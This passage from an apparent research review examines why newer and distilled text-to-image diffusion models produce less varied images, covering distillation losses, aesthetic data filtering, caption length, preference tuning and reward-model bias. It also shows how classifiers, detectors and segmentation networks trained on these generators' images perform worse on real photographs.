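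Wang and colleagues also directly compared images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo student, making 100 images with each model for each of three prompts that both always got right. The average CLIP distance between two of the teacher's images was 2.5 to 3.4 times the distance between two of the student's. Failed images can't explain this gap, because there were none, but three prompts are too few to estimate its typical size.

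In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared distilled models with their teachers on 100 prompts, using ten seeds for each. By a similar measure based on DINOv3 features, students trained with distribution matching were 20% less diverse than their teacher for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 17% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 35% for FLUX.1-dev.

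### The same teacher with three different losses

The five students differ in design, training data and teacher as well as in objective, so LCM-SDXL might have kept its lead for reasons unrelated to consistency training. To isolate the objective, Wang and colleagues distilled FLUX.1-dev into the same four-step student three times, using the same million images and changing only the loss. They used DMD2, ADD and a version of MeanFlow that learns from the teacher. At regular points in training, they generated 128 images for each GenEval2 prompt and measured the CLIP distance between images from the same prompt.

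| Loss | Best of 64 images during training | Variety within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | Rose early, then fell | Shrank sharply |
| ADD | Peaked early and stayed below the teacher | Steady, but well below the teacher |
| MeanFlow | Kept rising and finished above the teacher | Nearly constant |

At the end of training, the ADD student still beat the teacher when each made 16 or fewer images, but was behind at 32 and 64. The MeanFlow student was ahead at every number of images tested. DMD2 peaked early, so training length also matters, and stopping sooner may keep more variety.

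Stronger guidance made DMD2's decline worse but did not cause all of it. All three students in the experiment used a guidance setting of 3.5, so a difference in that setting can't explain why DMD2 lost variety and MeanFlow did not. Wang and colleagues then trained and tested DMD2 at settings of 1 and 7. Even at 1, its best-of-64 score and variety both fell late in training. At 7 the decline was worse, and by the end the student trailed the teacher by more than 11 points with 64 images.

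This separates the objective from the guidance setting, but not from guidance altogether, because FLUX.1-dev has guidance built into its weights and a setting of 1 still applies weak guidance. The result also comes from a single teacher, at 512 × 512 pixels.

Wang and colleagues found a similar split in video models. Students trained with distribution matching outperformed the slow model at first, but lost this advantage as the number of videos grew. A consistency-trained student gradually caught up on following the prompt, but its visual quality stayed lower, so keeping variety may lower quality.

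### Structure fixed in the first step

Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, looked for the point in sampling at which distilled models lose variety. At any step, the network's guess of the noise implies a guess of the finished picture:

$$\tilde{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here x_t is the noisy latent and ᾱ_t is the share of the signal's variance that remains at step t. They computed this guess at each step for 10,000 captions and measured its DreamSim distance from the final image. Distilled versions of Stable Diffusion XL had settled the structure of the image after one step. The base model needed about 15 of its 50 steps to reach a similar point.

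One likely reason distilled models produce less varied images is that each of their steps covers more distance. The base model's first guess is close to an average of all the images that fit the prompt, but the sampler moves only a little toward it, so the seed can still affect later guesses. A four-step student has to produce a recognisable picture from pure noise in its first step. If it chooses nearly the same layout for every seed, the remaining three steps mostly add detail.

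To test whether the first step causes the loss of diversity, Gandikota and Bau ran the base model for the first of four steps and the distilled model for the other three. They measured diversity as the average DreamSim distance between 100 images for each of five prompts, and computed FID against 30,000 real photographs.

| Model | Per-prompt diversity | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
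| Base, 50 steps | 0.337 | 12.74 | 9.22 |
| Distilled, 4 steps | 0.264 | 15.52 | 0.64 |
| Base for the first step, then distilled | 0.350 | 10.79 | 0.64 |

The combination recovered all of the lost diversity on average, though it stayed slightly below the base model for "sunset beach" and "person". Leaving out the distilled model's first step also improved FID, to 10.12, but the images matched the prompt less well than the combination's did. So the distilled first step seems to restrict the later ones.

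Distillation also seems to preserve the knowledge needed for varied images. Gandikota and Bau trained small add-on controls on the base model, such as one that changes a person's age, and these worked on four distilled models without retraining.

Some of the variety recovered in the first-step test may come from removing guidance. The combination was most diverse when the base model used almost no guidance in its step, while the distilled student had learned from a guided teacher. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the main reason. They trained a small correction to make the student's first step match the teacher's, and diversity fell only from 0.313 to 0.287 when they raised the teacher's guidance from 1 to 10. Students without a correction scored between 0.158 and 0.236.

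Tang and colleagues also repeated the replacement test on a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Using the teacher's path for only the first step raised diversity from 0.214 to 0.312, with increases for 98 of 100 prompts. This was 91% of the gain available from replacing more steps. Stable Diffusion XL is a U-Net and Stable Diffusion 3 is a transformer trained with flow matching, so the first-step effect is not specific to one type of network. But both tests used students trained with distribution matching, so they don't show whether a MeanFlow student's first step restricts variety in the same way.

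## How training data, captions and preference tuning reduce variety

Slow, undistilled models such as Stable Diffusion XL also produce less varied images than version 1.5, and guidance alone probably doesn't explain why. Some of the loss may come from how developers train the base model. They choose the training images and how to caption them, and many then tune the model towards pictures that people prefer. Controlled experiments that measure variety exist mainly for preference tuning, while the evidence on image selection and captions is indirect.

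### Choosing attractive images

Stability AI trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on images from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion web images with captions. LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, also released a program that predicts how attractive people would find an image. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined this predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. Among the images with English captions, about 1.2 billion score at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 of those, roughly one in 1,900, score at least 6.5.

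According to the Stable Diffusion model cards, version 1.5 finished its training on images with an aesthetic score of 5 or more, while version 2.1 trained on images that scored 4.5 or more. Version 1.5's final filter was therefore stricter, but its training began on web images without an aesthetic filter, so its earlier training images were more varied.

Version 1.5 was trained on more strictly filtered data than version 2.1. In tests by Astolfi and colleagues, it had lower recall but higher per-prompt diversity, so the model with stricter filtering was not less varied on both measures. The two versions also use different text encoders, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of filtering.

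Filtering by the predictor's scores removes some kinds of picture far more than others. Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The median score was below 5 in 15 of the museum's 19 departments, so version 1.5's threshold would discard at least half of the images in each of those departments. European paintings had a median of 5.73, and Greek and Roman art had 4.29. Part of the gap may arise because the predictor gives higher scores to flat, figurative art than to photographs of objects. But scores also varied widely among paintings. On WikiArt, an online collection, 40% of portraits scored at least 6, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did.

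Taylor and colleagues also found that captions mentioning women were over-represented among images scoring 6.5 or more, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. This doesn't show that the predictor responds to the people themselves. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) points out that earlier audits did not separate the effect of one attribute from the rest of the picture. For example, photographs of women may be posed and carefully lit more often.

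It is also unclear whether the score measures attractiveness. Taylor and colleagues concluded that it mostly tracks photorealism. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* found that it was unduly high for anime and casual snapshots and had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings. The two studies used different images, so both findings could be right.

None of this work trained the same generator with and without the filter and compared the variety of its images. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) came closest to having the means to do so, with more than 300 controlled training experiments on text-to-image models for *i1*. Those experiments did not cover data filtering.

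Their results suggest why developers might overlook a loss of variety. When they cut the number of distinct training images from 88.1 million to 4.4 million, the score on DPG-Bench, a test of how well images follow detailed prompts, fell only from 85.56 to 84.67. Removing iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of wild species, raised the scores on all three of their benchmarks, none of which measures how much images vary between seeds. Farnia and colleagues measured variety and found that it fell as they shrank a generator's training set.

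Some developers go further and finish training on a small set of hand-picked images. Meta's Emu, from 2023, is the best-known early example. Meta trained the model on 1.1 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on a few thousand that people had selected for their beauty. Meta wanted the look of those images to carry over to every other subject, so a shared style was part of the goal. In the main test, people chose which of two images they preferred. A model can win such a test with one good image per prompt, so the result is weak evidence of variety.

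### Longer captions

The text that accompanies a web image often describes it poorly and may be just a product name. Developers now use vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to write better captions. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 3 on an even mix of original and machine-written captions. Qwen-Image's developers had a vision-language model write detailed descriptions, and Z-Image's developers produced captions of several lengths. Nucleus-Image's developers kept several captions per image. Where the web text matched the picture moderately well, they also gave it to the captioning model to preserve names and other specific details.

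Longer captions can reduce per-prompt diversity even if no images are removed from the training set. Suppose the training set has four goldfish pictures, each described by one number. Two show bowls (1 and 3) and two show ponds (7 and 9), so the mean is 5 and the total variance is 10. A model that learns the data perfectly reproduces all four, but the captions determine whether the seed or the prompt selects between them.

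| Training captions | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a goldfish" for all four | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| "a goldfish in a bowl" or "a goldfish in a pond" | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| A different detailed caption for each | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With the two medium-length captions, the bowls average 2 and the ponds average 8. Each picture is 1 away from its own caption's average, so the variance within prompts is 1. Each of those averages is 3 away from the overall average of 5, so the variance between prompts is 9. Overall diversity is the same in every row if the user's prompts are as varied as the training captions, but someone who types one prompt and changes the seed gets much less variety in the lower rows.

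A model trained only on the longer captions has no training examples with the prompt "a goldfish". It should respond to that prompt with a mixture of all four pictures, but nothing in training teaches it to. If the model treats the bare name like the caption for a bowl, the variance across seeds is 1 instead of 10, and a goldfish in a bowl becomes its default picture. Keeping some short captions, as Stability AI did, should reduce this problem because the model learns that "a goldfish" goes with all four pictures.

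Zeng and colleagues tested part of this account by training models on the same images, from the large ImageNet-22K collection, with either short or long captions. They scored the models on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects. The model trained on long captions scored poorly on the original prompts, but its score recovered when the researchers repeated each prompt several times. Repetition adds no information, so the model did poorly at least partly because the prompts were short.

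Expanding each prompt into a paragraph with a small language model worked better still. It raised the score of the model trained on long captions to 0.73, well above the best score of the model trained on short captions. This gives developers a good reason to train on long captions and rewrite users' prompts. But a rewriter also fills in details that the user left open. If it returns the same paragraph about a glass bowl each time, changing the seed can no longer produce a pond.

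This experiment isolates the effect of caption length on prompt following. The researchers trained the two models needed to compare variety across seeds when the prompt is only a class name, but they did not report that comparison. The explanation would fit the finding of Adamkiewicz and colleagues that classifiers trained on images generated from class names do worse when the images come from newer models.

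Other evidence comes from changing the prompt given to a finished model. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* used prompts of 250 to 450 words. The average Vendi score per prompt, which estimates the number of effectively different images, was 1.92 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 1.32 for Qwen-Image when computed with DINOv3 features. The images also shared details that the prompts did not specify, such as hairstyle and background. Some of this similarity may be accurate, because a silk gown and soft daylight make some hairstyles and backgrounds more likely in real photographs too.

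### Stronger text encoders

Better text encoders could shift variation from the seed to the prompt in the same way. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses only CLIP. Later models added T5, a network trained on text alone, and many recent ones use a full language model or vision-language model. If the encoder fails to pass on a detail from the prompt, that detail varies with the seed, but an encoder that represents it properly keeps it consistent across images. Most models produced more varied images from OneIG-Bench's Chinese prompts, which fits this explanation.

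Zeng and colleagues swapped the text encoder and held the rest of their model fixed. T5-type encoders did best overall, ahead of a modern CLIP-style encoder and of language models without T5's encoder-decoder design. Larger encoders were not always better. Combining two encoders raised the DPG-Bench score from 84.66 to as much as 85.72. The experiments measured prompt following but not variety, so they don't show how much variety a stronger encoder removes.

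### Tuning a model towards human preferences

After the main training run, many developers adjust the model so that people like its pictures more. When they use reinforcement learning, the model generates images, a second network called a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. Developers usually train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of pictures.

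If p is the tuned model's distribution of images for a prompt and r(x) is the score of image x, the simplest objective is to maximise the average of r. The best solution is then to produce only the highest-scoring image, whatever the seed. To prevent this, developers can add a penalty for moving away from the original distribution p₀:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

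The number α sets the strength of the penalty. Let p\* be the distribution proportional to p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/α). The objective equals a constant minus α times the KL divergence of p from p\*, so it is largest when p = p\*.

A small bias in the reward model can therefore have a large effect. Suppose the original model draws bowls and ponds equally often, and the reward model scores bowls 0.1 higher. The tuned model then draws bowls 73% of the time with α = 0.1, 99.3% of the time with α = 0.02, and 100% of the time without a penalty.

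Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the loss of variety from preference tuning Preference Mode Collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They trace it to biases in reward models. The one they studied, HPS-v2.1, tends to favour smooth, glossy pictures. It gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered image made for a prompt that asked for minimalism. Adding "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image lowered the image's score.

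To measure the loss, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that each ask for something specific. There are 800 prompts in each of four groups:

- Identity prompts ask for portraits that combine three ages, six ethnicities, two genders and 40 facial features. The score is the average similarity between the faces, so lower is better.
- Style prompts name one of 27 art styles. The score estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images cover, relative to a second set of real paintings.
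- Layout prompts ask for two to five copies of an everyday object. The score is one minus the overlap between object positions in images from the same prompt.
- Tone prompts ask for a particular brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds up the spread of all three across the images.

Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with three published methods and one of their own, D²-Align. All four used HPS-v2.1 as the reward.

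| Model | Reward (HPS-v2.1) | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

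Flow-GRPO earned the highest reward and lost the most variety, with style coverage falling by 75% and tone variety by 59%. Every tuned model started from FLUX.1-dev, so differences in the original training data cannot explain the loss. The loss was also visible to twenty evaluators, who compared 80 sets of images and picked the model that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the untuned model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

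Three of the four scores compare images from different prompts. Long captions had made more of the variation depend on the prompt, and a model that draws the same face for a young man and an elderly woman has lost some of that variation. More varied prompts would not fully make up for this loss.

How much variety is lost depends on the reward. When Chen and colleagues added a CLIP score for agreement with the prompt, Flow-GRPO's style coverage was 0.133 instead of 0.044, still below the untuned model's 0.179. When they ran DanceGRPO with a corrected version of HPS-v2.1 and the same settings otherwise, style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and tone variety from 0.259 to 0.437. This supports their explanation that the reward model's bias causes much of the collapse. However, the original HPS-v2.1 score reached only 0.319 in that run, so weaker optimisation of that score may account for some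 of the gain.

The SRPO result also warrants caution because, although the tuned model kept most of its variety, it ended with a lower reward than the untuned model and trained for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for the two GRPO methods. The same researchers also created both the benchmark and the best-performing method.

The training algorithm matters as well. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 towards an aesthetic score in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*. They compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can move the model, with their own variant, LOOP. PPO learns from one image per prompt at a time. LOOP generates k images for the same prompt and judges each against the average of the others:

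$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If four images score 6, 7, 7 and 8, subtracting the average of the other three scores gives the last image 8 − 6.67 = 1.33 and the first 6 − 7.33 = −1.33. The researchers suggest that this rewards improvement across several different pictures, whereas PPO tends to strengthen a single dominant one.

PPO's images were the least varied for all four prompts tested (a hippopotamus, an octopus, a snail and a cheetah), as measured by the average CLIP distance between images in a batch. LOOP with k = 4 reached a higher reward and kept more variety, so a higher reward does not always mean less variety. Four one-animal prompts are a narrow test, though, and comparing two tuned models doesn't show how much variety either lost relative to the original. LOOP also has to generate k times as many images during training.

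Preference tuning can reduce the variety of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images too. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tuned the model towards LAION's aesthetic score, the kind of score used to filter its training data. Methods that directly followed the score's gradient reached high scores, but variety and agreement with the prompt fell sharply as the scores rose. PPO-style tuning lost variety quickly and never reached a comparable score.

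In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues limited how often the training program could query the aesthetic score, and all the methods included a penalty for departing from the original model. An existing method, SEIKO-Bootstrap, reached a score of 7.80 with an average DreamSim distance of 0.24 between images, while their own method reached 7.87 with a distance of 0.53. So even with a penalty, two models with nearly the same reward can differ about twofold in variety.

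### Why released models are hard to explain

Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and Z-Image all used direct preference optimization, according to their technical reports. This form of preference tuning learns from pairs of preferred and rejected images without a separate reward model. Qwen-Image and Z-Image also used reinforcement learning. The experiments on FLUX.1-dev show that preference tuning can remove a lot of variety, but the loss depends on the reward, the algorithm and the length of training, so we can't infer from them how much these three models lost.

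Undisclosed training recipes make the other choices even harder to assess. Astolfi and colleagues say their comparison could not test the effect of training data, because most developers don't disclose how they filter it. Zeng and colleagues add that the developers of many leading open-weight models don't disclose even the sources or size of their training sets, and publish few experiments that change one thing at a time. Stability AI named LAION as the source for its early models, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Taylor and colleagues found only a reference to "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". They suggest that lawsuits and criticism may have made developers more secretive.

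Qwen-Image's diversity score fell by almost a quarter with its December 2025 update. New data, different captions or further preference tuning could each have caused the drop, and the scores alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

With a fully open model such as i1, anyone can properly test how a training choice affects variety by changing only that choice, retraining the model and measuring the variety of its images. The results might not carry over to the largest models, because Zeng and colleagues worked with models of about 3 billion parameters or fewer and acknowledge that i1's images still look noticeably worse than those of leading models.

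## What happens to classifiers trained on images from newer models

If newer generators produce less varied images, a classifier trained on those images should recognise fewer real photographs. Researchers test this by measuring synthetic-to-real accuracy, the share of real test photographs that a classifier trained only on generated images labels correctly. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured it for thirteen open generators, using only the category name as the prompt. Accuracy was 45.5% with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, and 9.9% with images from Qwen-Image, released in 2025. Training on real photographs gave 73.0%. The decline between the two generators is uneven, and lost variety is not the only possible cause.

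### Why variety within a category matters

Training a classifier raises the probability it assigns to the correct label, and any feature that separates the categories in the training images can help do this. If every generated goldfish is in a bowl and every generated frog is in a pond, the rules "a bowl means a goldfish" and "fins mean a goldfish" both label every generated image correctly. Nothing in the training images favors fins, so the classifier can learn to rely on the bowl.

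Narrow categories can also put the boundary between categories in the wrong place, even without a misleading feature. Suppose each image is described by one number. Real goldfish average 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and real frogs average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The best single cut-off is about 4, which labels 91% of the goldfish and 98% of the frogs correctly. If a generator draws goldfish with a standard deviation of only 1, the best cut-off for its images is 3, which labels 99.9% of them correctly but only 84% of real goldfish.

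A classifier can also fail on real photographs because the generator draws the wrong thing. Two more tests help separate this fault from a lack of variety. One measures the classifier's accuracy on new images from the same generator. The other, real-to-synthetic accuracy, measures how well a classifier trained on real photographs does on generated images.

| Fault in the generated images | Accuracy on new images from the same generator | Real-to-synthetic accuracy | Synthetic-to-real accuracy |
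|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects, but too alike | High | High | Low |
| The same wrong object every time | High | Low | Low |
| Many different wrong objects | Low | Low | Low |

### Generated and real images before 2025

Early work already showed that the same generator can produce good or poor training images depending on its settings. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, generated 1.3 million images of ImageNet's thousand categories in 54 different ways and trained a classifier on each set. They varied the generator, the prompts and the guidance scale. To measure how recognisable the images were, they checked whether an accurate ImageNet classifier identified them. To measure diversity, they used the spread of that classifier's features within each category. These are some of the results for Stable Diffusion:

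| Prompt | Guidance scale | Accuracy on real photographs | Recognisability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 2 | 47.8% | 0.603 | 0.718 |
| Caption of a real photograph | 2 | 55.0% | 0.573 | 0.757 |
| Invented sentence | 2 | 38.4% | 0.315 | 0.850 |
| Class name | 7.5 | 31.2% | 0.780 | 0.541 |
| Caption of a real photograph | 7.5 | 40.4% | 0.725 | 0.632 |

Raising the guidance scale from 2 to 7.5 made the images easier to recognise but less varied, and accuracy fell by about 15 points whether the prompts were captions or class names. Captions gave accuracy 7 to 9 points higher than class names. Using a small language model to turn each class name into 100 sentences for prompts produced the most varied images in the table but the lowest accuracy at a scale of 2, because many of the images did not clearly show the right object.

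The best guidance scale also depended on the generator. With caption prompts, it was 2 for Stable Diffusion, 1.5 for Google's Imagen and 0.3 for Google's Muse. With class names, which add less variety to the images than captions do, it was 1.5 for Stable Diffusion.

No setting matched real photographs. Fan and colleagues attribute this mainly to categories that the generators cannot draw properly. Categories with more recognisable images gained more from extra training data, but diversity within a category had almost no correlation with that gain. This is the best evidence against low diversity as the main problem. However, they computed each category's diversity from only 50 images and note that the measure may be noisy. They also made this comparison with caption prompts at a guidance scale of 2, where Stable Diffusion's images are fairly varied. Low diversity may matter more for a generator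 that draws the right object in almost the same way every time.

In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared generated images with photographs from the generator's own training data. Generated images cannot contain more information about that data than the data itself. They adapted a CLIP network to new tasks using either images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or photographs retrieved from LAION-2B, the source of that model's training data. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's features. For telling aircraft models apart, accuracy was 64.9% without adaptation, 68.7% with 139,000 generated images, and 82.7% with the same number of retrieved photographs. About 500,000 generated images gave the same accuracy as 15,000 retrieved ones.

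In another experiment, they added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which kept most of each scene but introduced the generator's rendering faults. Even a little noise lowered accuracy on aircraft, but on ImageNet it made little difference until it was fairly strong. On both, photographs with moderately strong faults still made better training images than fully generated ones, so the content of generated images matters as well as the rendering. Some generated Airbus A320s, for example, had the wrong number of engines.

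Geng and colleagues also tried Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.3, and retrieved photographs were again better training data than the generated images. These early versions share one design, so the comparison could not show whether later designs make better or worse training images.

### The first sign of a decline

*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, February 2025) compared four models to choose a generator for its main experiments. The researchers generated 130,000 images of 100 ImageNet categories with each model, using only class names as prompts, and trained the same kind of transformer classifier on each set.

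| Generator | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 59.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 52.8% |

The two oldest models did best, so Askari-Hemmat and colleagues used version 1.5 for everything else. They suggest that the newer models did worse because their images are less diverse, and they cite a comparison by Astolfi and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers. The test of the four models did not measure diversity, and all four come from one family.

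### Thirteen generators with the same recipe

Adamkiewicz and colleagues extended the comparison to models from several developers. They generated 100,000 images with each model, 500 for each of 200 ImageNet categories. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from scratch on each set for 80 passes through the data. The test set had 50 real photographs per category, so random guessing would score 0.5%.

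The researchers kept the settings the same as far as possible. The guidance scale was 2.0, and the models took 50 denoising steps, or four if distilled. All images were 512 × 512 pixels except those from Stable Diffusion XL, which needs 1024 × 1024. They then shrank every image to 256 × 256. They chose the best version of each classifier by its performance on held-out generated images, since someone without real photographs would have to do the same.

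The table gives the results with class-name prompts. The last column is the classifier's accuracy on a second set of images from the generator that made its training images.

| Generator | Year | Steps | Real photographs | New images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *(real training photographs)* | | | 73.0% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 50 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 50 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
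| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 50 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 4 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 50 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 50 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 2024 | 4 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 50 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 50 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 4 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
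| Sana | 2024 | 50 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 50 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 50 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The paper's conclusion gives the number of generators as fourteen, but the results cover thirteen. The sample images include another generator, labelled "pixelart", that has no accuracy score, which may account for the difference.

No newer generator matched Stable Diffusion 1.5, but classifier accuracy did not fall steadily with each release. Stable Diffusion 3 came out about a year after XL and scored 9 points higher. Lumina 2 beat the older FLUX.1-dev. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium beat 3.5 Large, a bigger model from the same release, by almost 11 points.

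Across the ten undistilled generators, the rank correlation between release date and classifier accuracy is about −0.7. It weakens to about −0.5 without the oldest and newest models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Qwen-Image, which could easily arise by chance with only eight models. The results therefore support the claim that newer models are worse than version 1.5 more strongly than they support a steady yearly decline.

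Classifiers trained on images from distilled models did especially badly. Those trained on SDXL-Turbo images scored 20 points below those trained on Stable Diffusion XL images, and the gap between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and its teacher was 13 points. This fits the loss of variety in fast models. None of the 2022 models are distilled, so a plot of all thirteen generators by date mixes the effect of distillation with the trend over time. FLUX.1 schnell was only 3 points behind FLUX.1-dev, but FLUX.1-dev is itself distilled, with guidance built in, so this gap doesn't compare a distilled model with an undistilled teacher.

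The researchers also compared accuracy with two measures of how well each generator follows prompts: GenEval, the benchmark of short prompts about objects, and CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to compare each image with its prompt. Generators with higher scores tended to make worse training images when prompted with class names. The pattern held for ResNet-50, ViT-Ti, ConvNeXt-Ti and Swin-Ti, so it does not depend on a particular classifier design.

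### Object detection and segmentation

To see whether the decline extends to other tasks, Adamkiewicz and colleagues also trained an object detector, which draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation network, which marks the pixels in each object. They reused the images generated from class names. A separate model, SAM3, supplied the boxes and outlines for both the generated images and real photographs.

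They scored detection by average precision (AP), which measures how well a model finds objects and places boxes around them. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training images | Detection (AP) | Segmentation (mIoU) |
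|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 20.2 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11.9 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 11.0 | 40.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 6.5 | 27.9 |
| Lumina 2 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.1 | 12.6 |

Both scores fell with every newer generator in this smaller group, though Stable Diffusion 3 was close to Stable Diffusion 1.5 on detection. Training on the newer images left both networks much less able to handle real images, even though they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on real ImageNet photographs. The detector trained on Qwen-Image's output reached an AP of 69.5 on other images from Qwen-Image, but only 3.1 on real photographs.

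A summary table in the paper mistakenly lists a segmentation score of 47.6 for real photographs, slightly below the score for Stable Diffusion 1.5. That number is a detection score, the AP under a looser standard for box placement. The correct segmentation score, given in the detailed results, is 75.2.

### Evidence about the cause

Nine of the thirteen classifiers scored above 90% on new images from their own generator, which rules out the explanation that the classifiers simply failed to learn. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found high real-to-synthetic accuracy, meaning that a classifier trained on real photographs usually recognised the objects in the generated images. Together, these results match the first row of the table of faults, in which the objects are correct but too alike.

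Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an exception, because the classifier trained on its images scored only 51.6% on images from the same model. This suggests the images are unclear or often show the wrong thing, rather than being too similar. The decline from version 1.5 to 2.1 may therefore have a different cause from the decline to Qwen-Image.

Classifiers that are equally accurate on images from their own generators can differ widely in accuracy on real photographs. Those trained on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 schnell both scored about 94.5% on their own generator's images, but 38.9% and 16.1% on real photographs. Generated categories can be easy to separate because each contains little variety or because each carries some regular quirk of the generator, and this test doesn't show which is the cause.

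Density and coverage give more direct evidence about variety. The researchers computed them with CLIP features, using 100,000 images, with the real training photographs as the reference. The generators with low density and high coverage made the best training images. Many of the worst had high density and low coverage, which means that their images cluster around a small share of the real ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and Sana were low on both measures, so their images lie away from the real ones. Sample images are consistent with these results, as Stable Diffusion XL tends to produce art-like pictures when the prompt is only a name, while newer models often centre the object in front of a blurred or plain background.

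In one version of their abstract, Adamkiewicz and colleagues blame a loss of diversity and of agreement between images and labels. In the conference proceedings version, they blame a loss of diversity and of coverage of the real data. The second version fits their results better, because the newer models scored higher on prompt following and classifiers trained on real photographs recognised most of the images.

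This evidence is a correlation across thirteen models that differ in many ways. No one has taken a single generator, reduced only its variety and retrained the classifiers. The closest experiment is Fan and colleagues' test of guidance, in which a higher scale reduced both variety and classifier accuracy while making the images easier to recognise. A higher scale can also change colours and textures, so this test does not fully isolate the effect of variety.

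Generated images may also differ from photographs in ways that have little to do with variety, such as texture and fine detail. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested this by removing some of the information from both real and generated images, training classifiers on what was left, and checking whether the performance gap between training on generated images and training on real ones shrank.

- To keep only shape, they converted the images to depth maps, which record how far away each point is and contain no colour or texture.
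- To keep only texture, they used BagNet, a classifier that looks at patches of 9 × 9 pixels and cannot see how the patches fit together.
- To separate coarse from fine detail, they filtered the images by spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry smooth changes across the picture, and high frequencies carry edges and fine patterns.

The gap was much smaller for shape than for texture, and smaller for coarse detail than for fine detail. Generators therefore reproduce the layout of objects better than their surfaces.

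The paper defines its two filters the wrong way round. Its "high-pass" filter keeps the lowest fifth of the frequencies, and its "low-pass" filter keeps the highest fifth. The discussion of the results uses the terms in their usual sense, and the findings make sense only that way.

Part of the loss of fine detail comes from the autoencoder. To measure its share, Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed the real training photographs through three autoencoders, trained classifiers on the reconstructions, and tested those classifiers on unaltered photographs.

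| Training photographs | All detail | Fine detail only | Coarse detail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Through Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
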